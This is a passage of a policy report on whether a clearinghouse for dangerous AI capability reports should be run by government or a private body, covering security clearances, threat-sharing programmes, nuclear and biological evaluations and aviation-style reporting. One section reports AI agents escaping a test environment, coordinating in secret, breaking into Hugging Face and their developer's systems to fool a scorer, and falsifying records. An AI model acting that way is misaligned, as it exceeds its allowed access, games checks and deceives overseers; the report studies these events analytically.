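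The order's definition of "private sector" concentrates on people who help protect critical infrastructure, such as its owners and the experts who advise them. It also includes others who cannot get a clearance through the industrial programme but who the Secretary of Homeland Security decides need one. An AI company's biosecurity lead might qualify, but the Secretary would presumably have to connect the person's work to infrastructure, since the whole definition concerns people "critically involved" in protecting it.

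The order sets looser requirements for people than for facilities. A private office that stores or uses classified documents still has to meet the industrial programme's standards. Whatever the government shares also remains under federal control, so a private clearinghouse would hold the documents on the government's behalf.

The second order, the White House's *Executive Order 13691* (2015), is closer to what an AI clearinghouse needs. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to encourage information sharing and analysis organisations, a broader category than the ISACs that serve particular industries. These organisations can form around any common interest, including a new threat, and may be commercial or non-profit. The order let the department make agreements with them and decide whether they and their members should have clearances. According to a White House fact sheet, classified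 information could give useful context to those defending private networks.

The order covers only cybersecurity. A clearinghouse could use it to get intelligence about hackers who might exploit a model, but probably not about a biological weapons programme.

The programme that carries out the order is narrower still, accepting only organisations that don't need to store classified information, have no other agreement requiring access to it and have no existing clearance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would presumably fail the last two conditions because of their government work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* (2020), the department takes on responsibilities similar to a security officer's, which would save effort for a small clearinghouse that qualified.

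It is also more open to organisations under foreign influence. Homeland Security may sponsor such an organisation if the information is releasable to the country concerned and includes no nuclear weapons data, and if the other security agencies accept the safeguards. If those agencies object, the department can ask the President's national security adviser to decide. The route was designed for banks and power plants, but a British-owned AI company that runs infrastructure might be able to use it.

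### Electric utilities and a national laboratory

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program shows how an industry can benefit from secret intelligence that most of its members do not hold. The Electricity ISAC manages the programme with the Energy Department, and the utilities pay part of the cost.

A participating utility installs a device at the edge of its network. The device records data about incoming and outgoing traffic, such as the addresses at each end, then encrypts the data and sends it to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. Analysts there compare it with what the government knows about foreign hackers, including classified information. If they find a connection to a server that a hostile intelligence service uses, the utility gets an unclassified warning and advice. The Electricity ISAC can then warn other utilities without naming the first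 one. Some utility staff have security clearances and can attend classified briefings, but a utility can act on the warnings without any cleared staff.

The Energy Department has said that the participating utilities serve about three-quarters of electricity customers in the continental United States. This is impressive for a voluntary programme, although a few large utilities can account for many customers. The figure also doesn't show how many attacks the programme has stopped that a commercial security firm would have missed.

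The programme doesn't clearly support either side of the argument over location. A private ISAC manages it, and a government laboratory does the classified work. But Battelle, a private non-profit, has run that laboratory under contract since 1965, so many of the people handling government secrets there work for a private employer. Clearances, approved premises and the government's control of the information make the arrangement secure.

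An AI clearinghouse could divide the work the same way. It would receive a developer's virology results, sort them, and send the worrying ones to a national laboratory, which would compare them with intelligence. The laboratory would return an unclassified answer, perhaps only a level of urgency and a recommendation to delay release, so the clearinghouse would hold no classified information.

The comparison would be harder to make than it is for network traffic. A computer can check millions of addresses against a list of suspicious servers, but it takes expert judgement to decide whether a model's advice would help a particular weapons programme. The answer may also reveal more than a blocked address does, because it can hint at what a hostile programme lacks.

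### Secret indicators at internet providers

Under the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme, the Department of Homeland Security gave classified information about cyberattacks to internet providers such as AT&T and CenturyLink, which held it on their own premises and had cleared staff and secure facilities. Executive Order 13636, which the White House issued in February 2013, called for expanding the programme to every critical infrastructure sector.

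If the department knew that a foreign agency was sending infected emails from a certain address, it gave the address to the provider, which loaded it into protected equipment. The equipment then quarantined any email from that address to a customer. The customer did not need a clearance because it never saw the address.

The department's inspector general reported in 2014 that only 40 infrastructure organisations were taking part in the programme and that 22 companies had signed agreements to join. The programme was growing slowly because the department had given it limited resources and done limited outreach. Staff also reviewed the indicators by hand, and the indicators were inconsistent in quality. These problems arose on the department's side of a young programme, and the providers had shown that they could hold the information.

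This model might suit DNA synthesis companies better than developers. A cleared screening firm could check orders against a classified list of worrying genetic sequences and tell the manufacturer only that an order needed review. The manufacturer would still learn something about the list from each flagged order, and a customer who sent enough test orders might work out part of it. The firm would therefore have to limit what it said and watch for such test orders.

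The Defense Department's programme for sharing cyber threat information with its contractors began with companies that had facility clearances and could receive classified reports. About 1,000 had joined by 2024, when the department changed the rules to admit contractors that handle sensitive defence information but lack clearances. This made tens of thousands more companies eligible. Those without clearances receive unclassified reports. Although the department knew its contractors well and had been clearing companies for decades, it found that requiring a clearance kept out many companies it wanted to reach.

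In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed how 14 agencies shared cyber threat information. It listed limits on sharing classified and sensitive material among the difficulties agencies and companies faced, and recommended that officials measure what the sharing achieved. Better measures would also help settle where an AI centre should sit, because participation figures don't indicate whether a private body used the intelligence well.

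### How long clearances take

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that does most background investigations, gave an industry committee its latest waiting times in 2026. ClearanceJobs reports the averages for people in industry who are applying for the first time:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
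| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

An expert who applied for a Top Secret clearance on 1 January would therefore get it, on average, around the start of September. In the biological-design example from O'Brien and colleagues, other actors could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. The clearinghouse would have to clear its experts in advance, because if it waited until the report arrived, most or all of the head start might be gone before they could read the intelligence.

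The figures look worse than earlier ones partly because DCSA has changed what it counts. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, but these covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The new averages cover all cases, so the difference does not prove that the process has slowed by 16 days for Top Secret and 41 for Secret.

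Other evidence suggests that delays are a lasting problem. GAO found that agencies had missed their timeliness goals for nearly every phase of the process, and average waits for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the government's Performance Accountability Council, is more encouraging about investigation times, which had fallen to 60 days for the most sensitive positions on the old measure. But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

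Even the official statistics need some caution. GAO found that 36 of the 42 timeliness figures it checked from the third quarter of fiscal 2024 were inaccurate, according to the jobs-board article *DCSA Processing Times*. DCSA says it corrected its method starting in fiscal 2025, so the error should not affect the 2026 figures.

Artificial intelligence may shorten the wait. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is using it for many small decisions that then go to a human. This could make investigations much faster, but the decision stage now takes more than half of the total time. An applicant whose investigation took an afternoon would still wait about four months for a decision unless that stage became faster too.

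A government clearinghouse would face most of the same delay, since federal employees also need background checks. It would have an advantage if it could borrow people who already had clearances, but a private body could do the same once it had a facility clearance. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving a vetted worker between organisations within the Defense Department takes up to two days. The difficulty is finding people with both a clearance and recent experience testing advanced models.

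A private body faces an extra delay while it waits for a facility clearance, and the length of that delay is hard to predict. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 per cent of them as incomplete, and quotes the agency as saying that it is "unable to provide a timeline." DCSA has a target of 14 days for 90 per cent of cases and 30 days for the rest, counting from when it receives the package. If it met that target, the extra wait would be trivial compared with the wait for staff. But the target is weak evidence of how long a new non-profit with six competing companies on its board would wait.

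An agency can also grant an interim facility clearance while the investigations continue. This would help a new clearinghouse that already had a sponsor, but the clearinghouse could not count on getting one because the decision is entirely the agency's.

### Staff who are not American citizens

Citizenship is a firmer barrier than time. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance. A few can get a limited access authorisation for a single project, but only if they have unusual skills that the government urgently needs and cannot find in a US citizen.

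An AI researcher might well meet that test, but the authorisation goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information, nuclear weapons data and anything another government has supplied in confidence. A Canadian virologist at the clearinghouse could perhaps see a classified technical manual, but not the intelligence report that explained why a capability mattered. Since intelligence is the main reason to give a clearinghouse classified access, the exception would rarely help.

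Some non-citizens could naturalise, but most permanent residents must wait five years before they are eligible. The application then takes nearly 13 months on average, according to the Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026), and approvals fell sharply in the first eight months of 2026.

The leading developers do not routinely publish how many of their staff this affects. The think tank MacroPolo made an indirect estimate from papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures include university researchers, and where people studied is a poor guide to their current citizenship because many have since become Americans. The problem is probably large, but the estimate cannot establish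 what share of a given company's safety team could attend a classified briefing.

The restriction is manageable for the clearinghouse itself. An office of 15 might need four or five people with clearances, and the rest could be citizens of any country. A federal office would have less freedom in hiring, because most federal jobs require citizenship even when the work is unclassified.

The restriction does more damage among the people who need to use the intelligence. If the person who designs a model's biological safeguards is French, the clearinghouse cannot explain the intelligence to her, whether it sits in government or the private sector. It can brief a cleared American colleague, who then has to ask her to change the design without giving the full reason. She may reasonably want to know why, and may build a worse safeguard if nobody can tell her.

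### What developers have asked for

Some developers want more contact with the intelligence agencies. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels between the leading laboratories and the intelligence community, and for faster security clearances for people in industry. The channels, which Anthropic compared to the ISACs, would carry warnings about cyberattacks and reports of people misusing models.

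Anthropic would benefit from such channels, which would help it protect its models from theft. But the request is also evidence against the idea that developers will resist any arrangement involving secrecy. In 2013 President Obama had already ordered Homeland Security to speed up clearances for people who run critical infrastructure, so the AI industry was asking for something that earlier industries had been promised. Getting a clearance still takes more than six months.

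CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, supports more sharing. It quotes companies' appeals to the Trump administration to confront "state-sponsored misuse and industrial espionage" and to simplify their dealings with national security agencies. It argues that the government has information about foreign spies and cyberattacks that companies need, and that a company may need years to build defences that can protect a model against a hostile state. The Frontier Model Forum could be a contact point so that agencies need not deal with each developer separately.

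CSET accepts that sharing some intelligence would reveal too much about its source. Agencies could still share lessons from protecting their own facilities, and engineers can use many of these without knowing which attacks prompted them. For example, an agency could recommend separating the computers that store a model from those that employees use for email, without naming the foreign unit that had exploited the connection between them.

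CSET's argument for giving companies intelligence is strongest for protecting models from theft. It is less complete for capability reports, because general security advice cannot tell a developer whether its model gives somebody something they lacked. CSET also suggests that a government body such as CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive and distribute sensitive reports. Its argument is therefore compatible with a government clearinghouse, and supporters of a private one would have to show some other advantage.

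### What the rules forbid and what they delay

The firmest prohibitions would stop a private clearinghouse from deciding what is classified and who may receive it. The clearinghouse could carry an agency's markings over to its own analysis, but only an agency could classify a new finding or a compilation of unclassified reports. Each member company would need its own facility clearance to receive classified material, and an agency would have to confirm the need-to-know of the company's staff.

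The sponsor would also have some control over what the clearinghouse told the public, because the government must approve the release of information about a contract that requires classified access. An annual report that criticised the sponsor's slow response could need that approval. The clearinghouse could limit the restriction to its classified work by putting that work under a separate agreement.

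The sponsoring agency could also end a private body's access to classified information. Once an organisation no longer needs that information for a government requirement, officials terminate its clearance, and it must return or dispose of the documents. A private body that built its whole service around intelligence would depend on an agency continuing to sponsor it. One that used intelligence only to check a few urgent reports could keep running without it, though it might judge those reports less well.

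Waiting times, storage approvals and foreign members are a different kind of obstacle, which money and early preparation can reduce. A private clearinghouse could open with unclassified reports, hire a few people who already have clearances, and use a national laboratory for classified comparisons until its own storage is approved. The secrecy rules are therefore a good argument for having a government partner, but a weak one for making the whole clearinghouse a government office.

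Three pieces of evidence would make the remaining choice easier. DCSA could publish how long non-profits have waited for facility clearances, and developers could disclose how many of their safety staff are US citizens and how many hold clearances. The government could also run a timed exercise that gives the same fictional capability report to a federal office and to a private one with a laboratory partner. A private team that took two days longer to produce a warning might be acceptable in exchange for its wider choice of staff, but a delay of two months would give Congress a strong reason to keep at least the urgent cases in government.

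## Whether judging a report takes secret knowledge

The more often a clearinghouse's analysts need intelligence, the more it loses by waiting for access. To judge a capability report, they have to work out whether the test was sound, whether the model's answers would help an attacker, and whether anyone hostile could use that help. Checking the test takes knowledge of AI, which is mostly in companies and private testing groups. Classified information can help with the other two questions, but much more for some dangers than for others.

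### Nuclear weapons

Secret knowledge matters most for nuclear weapons, because the correct answers are secret. Anyone testing whether a model can help design a bomb needs an answer key. An accurate key would almost certainly contain Restricted Data, even if a company's physicists had worked it out from textbooks, and the company could not lawfully share it with uncleared staff.

The people who can reliably tell a correct detail of nuclear weapon design from a plausible mistake work in the weapons programme. If they told an uncleared engineer that an AI model had got such a detail right, they would confirm a secret. A company can ask its model questions about nuclear weapons and notice that the answers look detailed, but it cannot lawfully find out on its own whether they are correct.

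Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, use a case from 1979 to show how far the rule can reach. The writer Howard Morland had put together an explanation of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print it. The Energy Department argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together. A federal judge, with some misgivings, temporarily blocked the article.

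Zhang and Henderson think courts would probably treat a model's output the same way. They may be too confident, since the ruling was a preliminary one by a single trial judge, and the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. The criminal penalties they describe also require an intent to injure the United States, or a reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. However, Zhang and Henderson point out that a developer's own public warnings about nuclear risk could help prove it had such a reason. Few companies would want to write an answer key while the law is uncertain.

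The Code of Federal Regulations lets a business apply for a permit to see Restricted Data if it explains in detail what it needs and why. But these permits are for civil uses of atomic energy, so they would not help with weapon design.

Anthropic's solution was to work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. Starting in April 2024, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude, Anthropic's model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a Top Secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no leading model had run in one before. Later that year, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* directed the Energy Department to develop rapid tests of AI models for nuclear risk, using Restricted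 Data and classified information about threats.

After a year of this testing, the NNSA and Anthropic built a safeguard that Anthropic's ordinary staff could work on. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the NNSA listed signs that distinguish a conversation about making a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and the team turned it into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign.

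Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the scores. NNSA experts checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test set had more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent correctly overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, about 220 would be harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 would be benign. With so few benign prompts, the classifier could still have a true false-alarm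 rate of almost 4 per cent and flag none of them. The prompts also came from the same agency's examples as the list, which probably made the test easier.

False alarms matter a lot in real use because very few conversations are about building bombs. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would give about 95 correct warnings and 10,000 wrong ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for live use.

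The classifier is good evidence that an agency can help a company block dangerous questions without revealing its own secrets. It is weaker evidence about capability reports, because it only recognises what a user is asking about. The NNSA's staff had to judge whether Claude's answers were dangerous, and Anthropic's announcement does not include their findings. Any clearinghouse, whether private or in the Commerce Department, would have to send a serious nuclear report to cleared experts at the Energy Department.

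Smaller developers may have no such relationship with the NNSA. Zhang and Henderson think private conversations with officials might work for a handful of large companies, but they want the government to publish thresholds and a procedure for everyone else. Even a large company's relationship with the government can break down. In February 2026, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that the dispute could affect the nuclear work.

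### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of Restricted Data. Scientists publish most of what they learn about pathogens and toxic chemicals, so a company can hire virologists to write difficult questions and mark the answers.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists tests of whether the model helped people trying to acquire a biological weapon. Other tests covered virology or ways to evade the screening of DNA orders, and experts also tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them.

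In May 2026 Anthropic assessed a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, and concluded that it did not go beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment among the subjects the company tested under its own safety policy, but does not list nuclear weapons. For biology, a developer seems able to make a difficult decision about its own product largely from published science.

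Secret intelligence is more useful for judging who would benefit. Hersman quotes a threshold for models that give substantial help to the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states. A tester can hardly apply this threshold without knowing roughly what such a programme can already do. Testers can learn what is possible from published science, but not which mistakes a particular group keeps making.

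The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how secret intelligence could help in judging a report. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop but are not known to have killed anyone, largely because they used a harmless strain meant for vaccinating animals. A model that pointed out this mistake would have been more dangerous to Tokyo than one that scored higher on a general virology test. Investigators worked out what had happened only years later, but an agency with a source inside the cult might have known in time to recognise which kind of AI advice mattered.

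Governments also do classified research on how pathogens might behave as weapons, which could help them judge a report about something no open laboratory has tried.

Intelligence about biological weapons has often been poor. Western agencies badly underestimated the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on an informant's false account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Intelligence can be a good reason to treat a report as more urgent, but an analyst would be unwise to set aside an alarming test result just because no agency had heard of a group that wanted the capability.

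### Software flaws

The NSA has other reasons to keep its benchmarking of models classified besides protecting the government's own attack methods. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune the model to do well on them. Foreign spies would also learn from a table of results which model was most worth stealing.

These concerns are reasonable, but not all of them require classification. A private evaluator can stop developers from training on its questions by not publishing them, and a confidentiality agreement can cover the scores. Classification is necessary if the test contains the government's own hacking tools, or if the result shows what those tools can do.

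Most defensive work on software does not require classified information. The people who find a flaw and the software's makers keep the details confidential, but not classified, until a patch is ready. The flaw then goes into a public catalogue, which grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024. CISA publishes a list of the flaws that attackers are known to have used, and private security companies regularly publish reports on foreign hacking units. An analyst with no clearance can therefore learn a good deal about the flaws and the attackers.

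Developers also measure hacking skill themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. One test is named after a version of the Firefox browser, which anyone can download and inspect. A clearinghouse could see from the results that the model deserved attention, and would need secret intelligence mainly to decide which targets to protect first. For example, if the NSA knew that a foreign unit was preparing to attack water companies, CISA could start with the software those companies use.

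A public test can also mislead in ways that classified intelligence would not correct. ExploitGym, another of Anthropic's tests, requires a model to break into a program using one particular flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An honest model could not get a perfect score, so an analyst who saw one should suspect cheating. Recognising this takes knowledge of the test and of how AI models behave under pressure.

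### AI systems acting outside their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. AI agents running on these models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not find out for about a week, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

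OpenAI could have worked this out from its own records, but its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. It later hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done and why.

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They interviewed nine of its researchers and collected more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The transcripts included the reasoning the models wrote before acting.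 METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the research model.

METR also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they thought it would check for cheating and they wanted to fool it. As METR understands it, the scorer would have accepted their answers anyway. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had given the usual explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but METR found that they could already produce the answers without doing the tasks.

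The agents' motive affects how seriously a clearinghouse should take the report. An agent that tries to alter the records of its own behaviour casts doubt on every later test of the same model, while one that steals answers spoils a single test. METR found that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained deliberate false entries by agents, although all the ones it found were small experiments and easy to spot. In Redwood's summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

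OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July. Its agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems between then and 19 July, and the investigators had no transcripts from those days. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

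OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, so METR could not question it. METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cuts marked in the text.

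Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words and the investigators had only six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had lied. Its findings about the motives of the agents in the transcripts are still the best public evidence available, but the precise figures make them look more certain than they are.

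METR also discloses a conflict of interest. While drafting the report, it was aware that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, thought that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates air crashes, would have.

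A security clearance would have solved almost none of these problems. OpenAI was withholding commercial secrets, and a clearance gives no right to see a company's files. An investigator with the legal power to demand records could have learned much more without reading any intelligence. Classified information might have helped only to establish whether a foreign intelligence service noticed and exploited the breach.

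The government also has less expertise in AI systems that escape control than in weapons. NIST lists nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks among the subjects of the interagency TRAINS taskforce, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The list is open-ended, but it does not include AI systems that escape control. By contrast, METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

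### Reports that look harmless

The argument so far rests on the assumption that someone without access to intelligence can at least recognise a worrying report and pass it on. Supporters of an intelligence-run centre can reply that the most important report may not look worrying.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model is better at suggesting substitutes for an industrial chemical. An analyst without a clearance would see a useful advance for manufacturers. A cleared analyst might know that a foreign weapons programme has tried for two years to buy that chemical and been blocked by export controls. The uncleared analyst would have no reason to ask for help, so a rule of sending only alarming reports to the intelligence agencies would miss this one.

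This is a serious objection to letting uncleared staff decide alone what the agencies see. Hersman designed her fusion centre to join companies' findings with intelligence, but she gives no example of intelligence changing how a capability report was interpreted. Agencies could hardly publish such an example, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. Officials could get some idea by having cleared and uncleared analysts rank the same reports separately, and could then publish how often the two groups disagreed.

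The remedy may take fairly little effort. O'Brien and colleagues expect the clearinghouse to receive between 2 and 20 reports a week. At that volume, it could copy all of them to a small team of cleared analysts without first deciding which ones mattered. This would work from a civilian office or a private one, provided companies agreed to let the agencies see everything they sent.

The alternative is to give uncleared staff a list of warning signs, like the one the NNSA wrote for Anthropic. A list would be quicker to use and keep most reports away from the intelligence agencies. But it would reveal to its readers what the government was worried about, and it would omit any danger its writers had not thought of. For chemical and biological reports, where a small detail may decide whether a hostile programme succeeds, copying everything seems safer.

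Analysts with security clearances can also misjudge a report if they do not know enough about AI. An analyst who saw a perfect ExploitGym score without knowing that many of the tasks were impossible might warn the whole government about the model's hacking skill and miss that it had cheated. Reports therefore need both readers who understand AI and readers with access to classified intelligence.

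A tear line can give people without clearances some of the secret knowledge, but how much it helps depends on the type of capability.

| Type of capability | What is secret | Who holds it | Would a tear line suffice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | Weapon design; what hostile programmes lack | Energy Department and its laboratories; intelligence agencies | Yes for building filters; no for checking whether a model's answers are correct |
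| Chemical and biological | Hostile groups' aims and difficulties; some defensive research | Intelligence agencies; defence and homeland security laboratories | Often, for telling a company what to block; less often for explaining why |
| Cyber | Government hacking tools; flaws kept for spying; some knowledge of foreign units | NSA and other agencies, though security companies also know much about foreign units | Usually, because a defender can fix a flaw without knowing who is using it |
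| Acting outside instructions | Mostly company secrets, such as transcripts and training methods | The developer | No, because investigators need access to the developer's records |

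## Whether companies will report candidly to government

The clearinghouse's analysts can judge only the reports they receive. A developer is usually the first to learn that its model can do something dangerous, and no federal law currently requires it to tell the government. The developer will have to decide whether reporting is worth the trouble that might follow.

### What a report can cost

Reporting to government could hurt a company in several ways. A regulator might treat the report as evidence that the company had broken a rule, or as a reason to write a new one. Prosecutors might read it, and a journalist or competitor might obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. An agency that buys the company's products might cancel a contract. The government might also block the model's release, which would probably cost a large developer the most.

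A company that cared only about money would report if R − B were less than q × S, where R is the loss it expects from reporting, B is the benefit (such as useful intelligence in return), S is the loss if the government discovers that it kept quiet, and q is the chance of discovery.

Suppose a company expects that reporting to government would delay a launch, costing it $50 million, and sees no benefit in reporting. It would lose $200 million if officials discovered that it had stayed silent, but it puts the chance of that at 10 per cent. The expected cost of silence is $20 million, so the company does not report. If outside testing raised the chance of discovery to 40 per cent, the expected cost would rise to $80 million and the company would report.

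Real companies are less calculating than this, and many of their employees worry about the harm their models could do. A company can also report without being candid, for instance by describing an alarming result vaguely. But the formula helps to sort the remedies, since each changes at least one of its four quantities.

### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation had the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly crashed the same way six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

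The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting confidential reports and promising limited immunity. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish pilots, took over the job of receiving the reports, and the FAA paid for it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly like this:

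1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts read the account and may telephone the reporter with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, keeping no record of the name.
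4. NASA removes other identifying details, and many of the reports go into a public database.

FAA rules bar the agency from taking enforcement action based on reports submitted to NASA, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

A pilot who reports a violation also gets some immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as through radar, it can still record it, but the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by showing the stamped strip. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

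NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. It has processed more than two million, and it says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume doesn't prove that every report is candid, since some pilots surely file mainly to get the strip. But it is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a federal agency that cannot punish them.

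The system therefore supports separating the clearinghouse from regulators more than it supports putting it outside government. It is also an imperfect guide to how AI companies would behave. There are only a handful of developers, so a clearinghouse could not conceal which one filed a report, as NASA can with tens of thousands of pilots. An AI company that reports a problem might also lose a product launch, and the kind of immunity that protects pilots from a suspended licence would not prevent that.

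### A decade of protection for cyber reports

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 kept the NSA from becoming companies' main point of contact and also tried to make companies less afraid of sharing. It covers cyber threat indicators, such as the address of a hostile server, and defensive measures. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) explains that the Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own networks for threats, and directs agencies to share classified and unclassified indicators with companies in return.

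The Act's protections closely match companies' concerns about sharing information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of commercial information, protection of attorney-client privilege, and precedence over state law. Inside Privacy also lists an exemption from freedom-of-information requests and limits on liability for sharing. Agencies may not use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities, but they may use it when writing rules on the security of information systems.

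The decline of the Department of Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing service suggests that legal protection is not enough to produce reports. The service lets participants' computers exchange indicators automatically. The department's inspector general, quoted in The Record, found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017. The number of indicators they shared fell by 93 per cent.

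The law was the same throughout this period and the earlier rise in sharing. According to WilmerHale, the department shared about 300,000 indicators and defensive measures with private bodies in 2017 and about 12 million in 2020. Something other than legal risk must explain most of the rise and fall.

The inspector general attributed the decline to the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. CISA, the cyber agency that runs the service, partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Washington Times (2024) links the decline to security concerns about the agency. Between 2020 and 2022, participation fell by 56 per cent and sharing by 93 per cent, so the average participant supplied about 84 per cent less. This is consistent with the loss of one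 or more large suppliers.

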